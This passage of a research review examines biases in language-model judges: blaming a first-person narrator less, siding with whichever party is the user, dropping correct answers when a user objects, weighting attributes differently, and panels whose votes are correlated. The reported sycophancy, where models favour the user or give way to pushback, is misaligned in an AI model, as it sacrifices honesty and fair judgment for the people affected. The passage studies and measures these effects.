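Some prompts showed the final message, which contains the attack, and others hid it. Questions about blame have no official right answer, so Farzi and colleagues counted a verdict as aligned if it named the attacker. The attacker may not always be the person most at fault, but a judge that ignored the narration would name the same person in every version. The table gives the percentage of aligned or correct answers, and the last column gives the difference between the two "Me" versions, calculated before rounding.

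| Question | Neutral | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, attack shown | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 12.0 |
| Blame, attack hidden | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 | 16.5 |
| Identification, attack shown | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 6.5 |
| Identification, attack hidden | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 | 8.5 |
| Detection, attack shown | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1.2 |
| Detection, attack hidden | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 | −0.5 |

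The judges detected the attack about equally often whoever "Me" was, but blamed the attacker less often when the attacker was "Me". Failure to detect the attack doesn't explain this, because among conversations where a judge had seen the attack and correctly reported one, it blamed the attacker 67.7% of the time in the neutral version and 57.7% when the attacker was "Me". Hiding the attack made the effect larger, so judges seem to rely more on the narration when they have less evidence.

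### How much of the change is due to the narrator

Farzi and colleagues also tracked how individual verdicts changed when the attacker became "Me". Of the verdicts that had blamed the attacker in the neutral version, 40.6% named someone else when the attack was hidden, compared with 26.8% when it was shown.

These percentages overstate the narrator's influence. With the attack hidden, the share of verdicts blaming the attacker fell from 48.2% to 38.3%, a loss of about a fifth. If two-fifths of the aligned verdicts changed, roughly half of those losses must have been offset by verdicts that switched to blaming the attacker. An inconsistent judge produces changes in both directions, and a judge that hasn't seen the attack is largely guessing, since picking a speaker at random would be right 36.1% of the time. Even on detection, where "Me" had no average effect, 17.1% of correct answers became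 wrong when the attack was hidden.

Replacing the username with another ordinary name, such as "Alex", would have measured this noise directly, but the experiment had no such control. The 12 and 16.5 points in the table are better estimates because they are averages, in which random changes largely cancel out.

Judges appear to identify the attacker better when someone other than the attacker is "Me" because they avoid accusing "Me", which leaves only the attacker to name in a conversation between two people. When the attack was hidden, identification improved over the neutral version by 16.2 points with two speakers but only 1.1 points with six.

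The judges also differed greatly. When the attack was shown, labelling the attacker "Me" cut aligned blame verdicts from 62.4% to 42.8% for Llama and from 63.4% to 45.2% for Qwen. Mistral's fell by 3.1 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 2.1, which is about its margin of error. Most of the average effect therefore comes from Llama and Qwen, both small open models, and it is unknown whether current frontier judges share it. But when the attack was hidden, GPT-4.1-mini blamed "Me" in 25.1% of the versions where "Me" was innocent, compared with 13.1% for Llama.

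*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of point of view with noise, although it uses moral stories rather than transcripts. Changing a story's point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, while surface edits altered 7.5%. Models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts even when the story was unchanged. The effect of point of view is therefore well above noise. Verdicts that spread the blame over several people were the easiest to overturn.

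A much smaller study, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), examined 72 responses to ambiguous social situations. The responses favored the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person versions and 7 of 36 third-person versions, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer result is that 63 of the 72 responses used words like "maybe" or "possibly" but still based the whole answer on one interpretation. A judge's balanced tone is therefore poor evidence that it considered both sides.

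Requests to an assistant are nearly always in the first person, so the same bias could affect a reward model. In the deposit case, a developer could test for it by changing "I have moved out and want my deposit back" to "a tenant has moved out and wants the deposit back" while keeping the two letters the same. If the preferred letter changes more often than it does under an ordinary paraphrase, the judge was favoring the tenant for being the narrator.

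### A user's objection and a side-by-side comparison

A model's judgment can depend on where a text appears in the conversation as well as on who tells the story. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently, with about half of the original answers correct. In one condition, the user presented the rival answer and its reasoning in a follow-up message. In the other, the model saw its own answer and the rival answer together, with the reasoning for the rival, and chose the more accurate one.

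On average, the models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. The gap was large for Llama-4-Maverick (65.1% against 40.6%) and smaller for GPT-4.1 (36.2% against 26.5%). GPT-4o-mini, however, adopted the rival answer more often in the side-by-side comparison.

Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong. Kim and Khashabi therefore subtracted the rate at which models abandoned correct answers from the rate at which they abandoned incorrect ones:

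$$\text{correction rate} = P(\text{adopt rival} \mid \text{original wrong}) - P(\text{adopt rival} \mid \text{original right})$$

A perfect judge would score 100 points, and one that always gave way would score zero. The models scored 24.6 in the comparison and 21.1 with the follow-up. When the user gave no reasons and wrote only "The answer should be C" (or whichever option the rival had picked), the models gave way 84.5% of the time, and the correction rate fell to 17.1.

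This favours the usual judging prompt, which presents both responses at once. The protection is modest, since the models still dropped a correct answer about 31% of the time in the comparison. The questions had right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a user's insistence would affect a choice that depends on whose interests count.

### Telling a model to disregard what it knows

An impartial judge's verdict shouldn't depend on which party is the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B can disregard this kind of information when told to. Unlike a person, a model can also answer without ever having seen the information, so the researchers could compare the two answers directly.

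One set of prompts described 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender and wrote a blinded version that mentioned neither. They scored each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table shows how far each model's answers were, on average, from its answer to the blinded version.

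| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy of the text | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from the answer they gave when the information was actually missing. The first three instructions reduced the overall differences between groups but didn't eliminate them, while the redacted copy left no significant difference. The instructions also shifted answers for everyone, which a developer who checked only for equal treatment of the groups would miss. For example, Qwen became much more likely to say yes when told to decide as if it didn't know.

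A gap of 1.34 raises a probability of 50% to 79%, but the same gap makes little practical difference to a model that was already almost certain. The distances therefore don't measure how many decisions changed.

The other set of prompts is closer to the problem of an impartial judge. It contained 60 disputes between two parties, over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or dirty dishes. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts in full, labelled "my side" and "their side", and asked which side the model would take. The researchers then swapped the labels, and also the order of the accounts, without changing the accounts themselves. If A and B are the parties, the bias towards the user is

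$$S = \log\frac{P(A \mid \text{A is the user})}{P(B \mid \text{A is the user})} - \log\frac{P(A \mid \text{B is the user})}{P(B \mid \text{B is the user})}$$

A model that judged only the accounts would score zero. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.34 and Qwen 16.10. The push towards the user in a single prompt is half the score, because the label works for A in one version and against A in the other. For GPT-4.1 this push is 4.67, enough to make a model that otherwise preferred neither party side with the user about 99% of the time. However, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of the disputes.

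Instructions in the prompt helped little. Qwen's score stayed above 11 with every prompt. GPT-4.1's score fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with instructions to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. With an instruction not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, its score fell to −5.94, meaning that it favoured the other party instead.

### Asking a copy that never saw the labels

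Christian and Mazor's alternative, which they call self-blinding, lets a model consult a copy of itself. For the disputes it works as follows:

1. The original model receives the dispute, including the labels that identify the user.
2. A second prompt contains the same two accounts but calls the parties by random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".
3. A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the earlier conversation, reads the second prompt and picks a side.
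4. The original model sees the copy's verdict and gives the final answer.

GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. Both did so a little more often when the copy had sided with the user. The rates were 83% against 76% for GPT-4.1, and 94% against 89% for Qwen. (Qwen's overall rate is lower than both of its parts, so it presumably covers a different set of cases.)

These rates allow a rough estimate of the bias that remains. Every dispute appears once with the user on each side, so the copy favours the user half the time. If f₊ is the rate at which the original follows a verdict for the user and f₋ the rate at which it follows a verdict against the user, then

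$$P(\text{final verdict favours the user}) = \tfrac{1}{2} f_{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f_{-})$$

This gives 53.5% for GPT-4.1 and 52.5% for Qwen, where an even-handed model would score 50%. On the decisions about race and gender, access to the copy's answer moved both models' answers closer to their blinded answers than giving no instruction did, and neither model then showed significant bias for or against any group.

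Christian and Mazor interpret the overruled verdicts as evidence that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That is possible, but the original model has also read the label "my side", which may still influence it as before. For a judging system, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because the developer can skip the fourth step and use the copy's verdict.

The developer should also write the second prompt, or have a program write it. In the results above, the researchers supplied the blinded version. When the models had to decide whether to consult a copy, Qwen almost never did so in the disputes. GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases but often left out information the copy needed. On the decisions about race and gender, GPT-4.1 removed every explicit mention of either, but a third of its requests under the "ignore" instruction still contained a gendered pronoun.

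### Prompts that ask for an impartial judge

A prompt that names the user and then asks for impartiality requires the judge to estimate its own bias and correct for it. GPT-4.1 corrected too little under two instructions and too much under a third, and a developer would have needed the blinded answers to tell which. Christian and Mazor did not test the exact words "be impartial", and newer models may correct themselves better. But adding the word "impartial" is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Chen and colleagues' "impartial external observer" mainly became harder to persuade.

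Withholding the user's identity is more reliable when possible. For the deposit letter, a developer could rewrite the request as "Person D rented a flat from Person Q and damaged it" and ask which letter is better for both. The rewrite should keep the damage, the repair cost and what each party can afford, because the impartial spectator is well informed and lacks only a personal stake.

Rewriting a real request is more limited because it contains only the tenant's account, whereas Christian and Mazor's prompts contained both parties' accounts. Anonymising the parties cannot supply what the landlord would have said. The letters being judged are also written on the tenant's behalf, so the judge can guess who asked for them. Even a judge that doesn't know who the user is may still favour tenants over landlords in general, or the reverse.

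A judge that is supposed to take the user's standpoint should not be blinded, because it has to know whose wishes to serve. Developers can test either kind of judge with a swap test, which changes who is asking but keeps the facts and the two letters fixed. An impartial judge should choose the same letter each time, while a judge serving the user should often change its choice when the parties' interests conflict. None of these experiments ran such a test on an assistant's responses. Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons are the closest, but they used exam questions, for which the better answer doesn't depend on who asks.

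## Which qualities a judge notices and how it weighs them

A judge told to evaluate as the landlord may switch its choice between two letters for either of two reasons. It may assess the letters differently, for example by no longer rating the one that hides the damage as persuasive. Or it may assess them exactly as before but give honesty more weight than persuasiveness. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first change perception and the second prioritisation, and measures them separately in 21 language-model judges.

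The study used 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and, in separate calls, compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, humour and verbosity. For each attribute, the judge said only which response had more of it, not whether more was better. Each judge made every attribute comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, which took 182.7 million calls in total. A comparison counted only if the judge picked the same response both times.

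### A verdict as a weighted sum

To link the two kinds of answer, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each judge's overall verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge chooses A}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k\, d_k\Big)$$

Here d is +1 if the judge finds more of attribute k in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The weight w is how strongly that attribute influences the verdict, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

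Take the two deposit letters again, the persuasive A and the honest B. Suppose that only two attributes matter, that b is 0, and that the weights are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Persuasiveness | Honesty | Weighted sum | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which letter has more | A (+1) | B (−1) | | |
| Tenant's weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Landlord's weights | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5 | 18% |

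The verdict flips even though both rows use the same reading of the letters. A change in perception can also flip it. If the judge learns that the landlord has dated photographs and then finds B more persuasive, the tenant's own weights give −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0, and the chance of choosing A drops to 12%. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether the weights or the perception changed.

The model correctly predicted 82% of the judges' verdicts on pairs it wasn't fitted to. Its weights summarise a judge's choices and don't describe what happens inside the judge's network.

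### What judges agree on when they choose different winners

Cao and colleagues compared the judges two at a time, leaving out the two smallest, which picked the response shown second about 80% of the time. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

One request was for the best home workout. Response A advised seeing a doctor and a trainer, and response B listed exercises. Eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found A more insightful.

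The 85.9% covers only comparisons on which both judges gave the same answer in both orders, about 22% of the total. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement between judges who chose different winners was 69.5%. Across all pairs, including those where the judges chose the same winner, they agreed on single readings of attributes no more often (76.5%) than on overall verdicts (76.7%). The overall verdicts came from one reading each, so the main comparison is between filtered attribute answers and unfiltered verdicts.

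The average also gives more weight to attributes that are easy to judge. When two judges chose different winners, both gave usable answers on verbosity in 52% of cases, and they agreed in 96% of those. For correctness of the final answer, the figures were only 11% and 66%. The consensus is therefore strongest on which response is longer, more detailed or more technical, and much weaker on correctness, which tends to matter more to the verdict.

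People showed a similar pattern in a small test. In 21 disputed cases, seven raters agreed with one another on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but 57.6% of overall choices. Cao and colleagues picked these cases because the differences were easy to see, so the figures don't show how common the pattern is.

### Different weights for the same attributes

Judges that perceive the same attributes can still choose different winners. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges both answered at least 20 of the same attribute questions and agreed on every one. The judges chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Part of the 14.5% may be noise, since each judge gave its overall verdict only once. The rate fell to 7.5% when the researchers required 40 shared questions, although that also changed which pairs qualified.

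The fitted weights are better evidence. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the two sets matched closely, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.61. Estimation error can't explain the gap, because 19 judges with identical true weights would have shown a correlation of about 0.94. Differences in how judges perceive the attributes can't explain it either, because the correlation was 0.58 when the researchers replaced every judge's attribute judgments with the majority's and refitted the weights.

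In that second fit, Gemma-4-31B put its largest weight on following instructions. Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B weighted formatting above everything else.

This stability holds for the whole collection, in which both halves contain the same mix of 17 datasets. Within a single dataset, the correlation between halves ranged from 0.19 to 0.78. A developer who fits weights to a few hundred comparisons of one kind should expect the individual weights to be much less certain, even if the verdicts they predict are good.

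Judges also disagree partly because they perceive attributes differently. A model using a judge's own attribute judgments and weights predicted 82.2% of its verdicts. Replacing the attribute judgments with another judge's lowered that share to 73.9%, while replacing the weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered it to 79.9%. The two swaps differ in size, so they don't measure which cause is bigger, but they count against explaining disagreement by weights alone.

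### Fitting the weights to someone else's choices

A developer can use the same model to adapt a judge without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgments the same but fitted the weights to the reference labels in each dataset rather than to the judge's own verdicts. These labels came from human raters, other models or a benchmark's answer key. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

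RM-Bench accounts for much of the average gain. In every pair taken from it, the preferred response is plain and the rejected one is elaborate, so weights that penalise length and formatting are almost enough to identify the preferred response. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 65% to 94%. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 points.

Reweighting lowered accuracy where a capable judge could work out the answer, since a weighted sum of impressions is a poor substitute for solving the problem. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, Kimi-K3's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 80.5%.

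With only 256 labels per dataset, the method beat fine-tuning on the same number of labels for all four judges tested. When all the labels were used, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. Comparing two responses on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 model calls, so in practice a developer would keep only the attributes that matter.

The result is only as good as the labels, and labels from different datasets can reflect opposite standards. Choosing the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset but 27% in PPE Best-of-K. To get a judge that weighs qualities as a landlord would, a developer would need a few hundred choices made by landlords.

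### Naming criteria does not set their weights

Most developers would rather write the criteria into the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested this approach on four judges. For each judge and dataset, they wrote a rubric from the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the reference labels. The judge then gave new overall verdicts with the rubric in its prompt. For comparison, they refitted the weights of the same six attributes and used the weighted sum as the verdict.

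They also measured whether the rubric moved the judge's weights towards the target. They fitted 87 weights **w** to the judge's new verdicts and compared them with the 87 weights **w**\* fitted to the reference labels:

$$\text{alignment} = 100 \times \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}^*}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^*\rVert}$$

Alignment is 100 when both sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

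| Judge | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric | Accuracy with six refitted weights | Alignment without rubric | Alignment with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

The rubric made every judge more accurate, but on Qwen3.5-4B it moved the weights away from the target. Cao and colleagues conclude that a rubric gives no direct control over weights, because it lists the criteria but leaves their weights to the judge.

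A judge can agree with the labels more often while its weights get worse, because attributes overlap. Suppose the longer response is always the more detailed one. A judge that puts all its weight on length and a judge that puts it all on detail will give identical verdicts, yet the alignment between their weights is 0. The real data show the same effect. When refitted with only six attributes, the weights for Qwen3.5-4B had an alignment of 57.3, below the 58.9 of the judge with no rubric, but were almost five points more accurate. A drop of 4.7 in alignment on one small model is therefore weak evidence that the rubric misdirected it.

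The rubric may also have changed what the judges noticed. A judge told to check for complete reasoning might spot a missing step that it overlooked before. For all four judges, the attribute judgments made without the rubric predicted the verdicts made with it less well, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. This could be because the judges noticed different things, or because they started combining attributes in a way that no weighted sum can express. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the attribute questions with the rubric in the prompt, which Cao and colleagues did not do.

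### Applying the method to a standpoint

The instruction "Judge as the landlord would" specifies even less than a rubric, since it names neither attributes nor weights. If naming six criteria doesn't reliably produce the intended weights, stating only a standpoint probably won't either. Reward models trained to follow a stated principle might do better, but the 21 judges here were general models.

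Cao and colleagues varied the judge and the reference labels, but never asked a judge to evaluate as the user or as an impartial observer. The differences in weights they found are between models, and don't show that a prompt can change a single model's weights by the same amount.

The list of 87 attributes would also need additions, because none of them covers who benefits from a response. Sycophancy, neutrality and personalisation come closest.

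A developer could add an attribute such as "protects the landlord's money", ask the attribute questions under the tenant's prompt and again under the landlord's, and then fit weights to the verdicts under each. The change of prompt should never affect which letter the judge calls longer, but it might affect which one it calls more persuasive, because the landlord knows different things from the tenant. If the attribute answers stay the same while the weights change, the standpoint has changed the judge's priorities. If only the explanations change, the standpoint has only changed how the judge words its reasons.

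### One criterion affects another

This procedure works only if a judge can assess one quality at a time, which early language-model judges could not do. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each designed to damage a particular quality. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a model trained for evaluation, score the texts on separate criteria. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 deducted.

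| Alteration | Criterion it should affect | Criteria it should not affect |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that conflicts with the source | Non-contradiction, 3.68 | Grammar, 2.78; coherence, 2.91 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar, 3.65 | Simplicity, 1.30; informativeness, 0.61 |

When a summary included a false statement about which tablet to buy, its grammar score fell three-quarters as much as its score for consistency with the source. GPT-4 let errors affect unrelated scores more than GPT-3.5 did. Telling the models to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The same pattern appeared when the prompt contained no criterion, so Hu and colleagues attribute it to the models' default way of evaluating rather than to badly written definitions of the criteria.

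The judges that Cao and colleagues tested are newer and can separate some qualities. Given two replies to a joke about whether 1 + 1 is 11, most of the 21 judges called one reply funnier (19 judges) and the other more rigorous (18). Their assessments of evaluative attributes, such as correctness, may depend more on which response they prefer. Judges agreed on verbosity about equally often whether they chose the same winner (93.5%) or different ones (92.5%), but agreement on the correctness of the final answer was 91.9% with the same winner and only 66.0% with different ones. The judges may have chosen different winners because they disagreed about correctness. But a judge that favors a response overall may also be more likely to call it correct, and then the large weight on correctness would partly reflect the verdict itself.

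Criteria can also interfere with one another when a judge applies a whole rubric at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on each criterion alone with its verdicts when the criterion appears in a full list. Further tests reorder the list, shorten it, or add criteria from unrelated conversations. On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria. Repeating a prompt unchanged left at least 98% of verdicts the same, so most of the difference comes from the other criteria in the list.

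All nine verdicts matched in 36% of the conversations. If each verdict independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, all nine would match 34% of the time, so the 36% figure is about what scattered changes would produce.

The paper's remedy is to train the judge on the verdicts it gives when it sees one criterion at a time. The model writes an evaluation covering the full list of criteria, a slowly updated copy of the model rereads each part with only the relevant criterion in view, and training moves the model's verdicts towards the copy's. On scientific questions, the agreement of Qwen3-8B rose from 77% to 91%. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B didn't improve. A developer can avoid the problem without training by making a separate call for each criterion.

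A standpoint adds one more item to a rubric, so it could interfere with verdicts on plain matters of fact, such as whether a letter mentions the damage.

### Whether several viewpoints make several judges

A developer who distrusts a single verdict might ask the same model to judge as the tenant, the landlord, a flatmate and a neutral observer, and then take a vote. How much that adds depends on how far the votes move together. If k votes each have variance σ² and every two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

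$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big]$$

Setting this equal to σ²/n, the variance of an average of n independent votes, gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation, 16 votes are equivalent to 16 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.34, they are equivalent to 16/6.1, or about 2.6, and with 0.51, to 16/8.65, or about 1.9. Adding more votes soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

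*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. On one of the three datasets, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On another task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the panel was worth a similar number of independent votes, 1.99.

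Rewording the prompt left the result between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. All nine models received the same new wording each time, so the experiment shows that a panel's errors stay correlated whichever shared prompt it uses. It did not test giving each member a different prompt. Kohli also did not test personas and allows that they could change the correlation.

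*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) is closer to the question. It is a company's study of its own product, which predicts from screenshots which version of a web page won a real trial with customers. Three panels cast 16 votes on each trial. The first used Gemini 3 Flash, the second a larger Gemini model, and the third Gemini 3 Flash with a redesigned prompt. Correlations within the panels ranged from 0.34 to 0.51, the two values worked out above.

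Panels that used different models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, and panels that used different prompts agreed at 0.88, so changing the prompt produced even less variety than changing the model. Each panel agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2, and panels mixing eight votes of each kind did no better than uniform ones. Fifteen professionals who judged 50 of the trials also overlapped heavily in their judgments. They were equivalent to only 1.8 independent experts and did no better than chance. Dooskin labels these results exploratory. The redesigned prompt also asked the same question as the old one, so neither panel had a standpoint of its own.

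The studies also differ in that Kohli measures the correlation between judges' errors, while Dooskin measures the correlation between their votes. Sixteen judges who were always right would vote identically, and the formula applied to their votes would count them as one judge, even though they made no errors. This hardly matters in Dooskin's data, because the correct answers explain so little of the judges' agreement.

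Differences in design don't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. On all seven datasets scored mainly on graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When a decision model called Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. This held whether the language models saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Some of the shared error may come from the instructions, because the human raters used the original guidelines and the judges used the researchers' own versions.

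None of these panels had members judging for different parties. The formula has to be interpreted differently for a panel that does, because it counts disagreement as error around one right answer, and votes cast for a tenant and for a landlord should differ wherever their interests conflict.

A hypothetical panel shows how much standpoints could add. Suppose a model votes four times from each of four standpoints, with a correlation of 0.5 between votes from the same standpoint. If votes from different standpoints correlate at 0.45, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.46 and the panel is equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. If they correlate at 0.1, the average is 0.18 and the panel is equivalent to 4.3. The second case is plausible, since GPT-4o's average blame ratings moved to opposite sides of the midpoint when it played the two parties to a quarrel. But a higher number doesn't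 prove better judgment, because 16 coin tosses would count as 16 independent votes under the same formula. Each standpoint therefore still needs a test of fidelity.

A developer could also build such a panel by fitting one set of weights to tenants' choices and another to landlords', for example with Gaebler and colleagues' rubric items, and applying both sets to the same attribute judgments. The verdicts would then differ because the two groups' priorities differ, not because a model was playing a role. Any mistake the model made in reading the letters would still affect both groups' verdicts.
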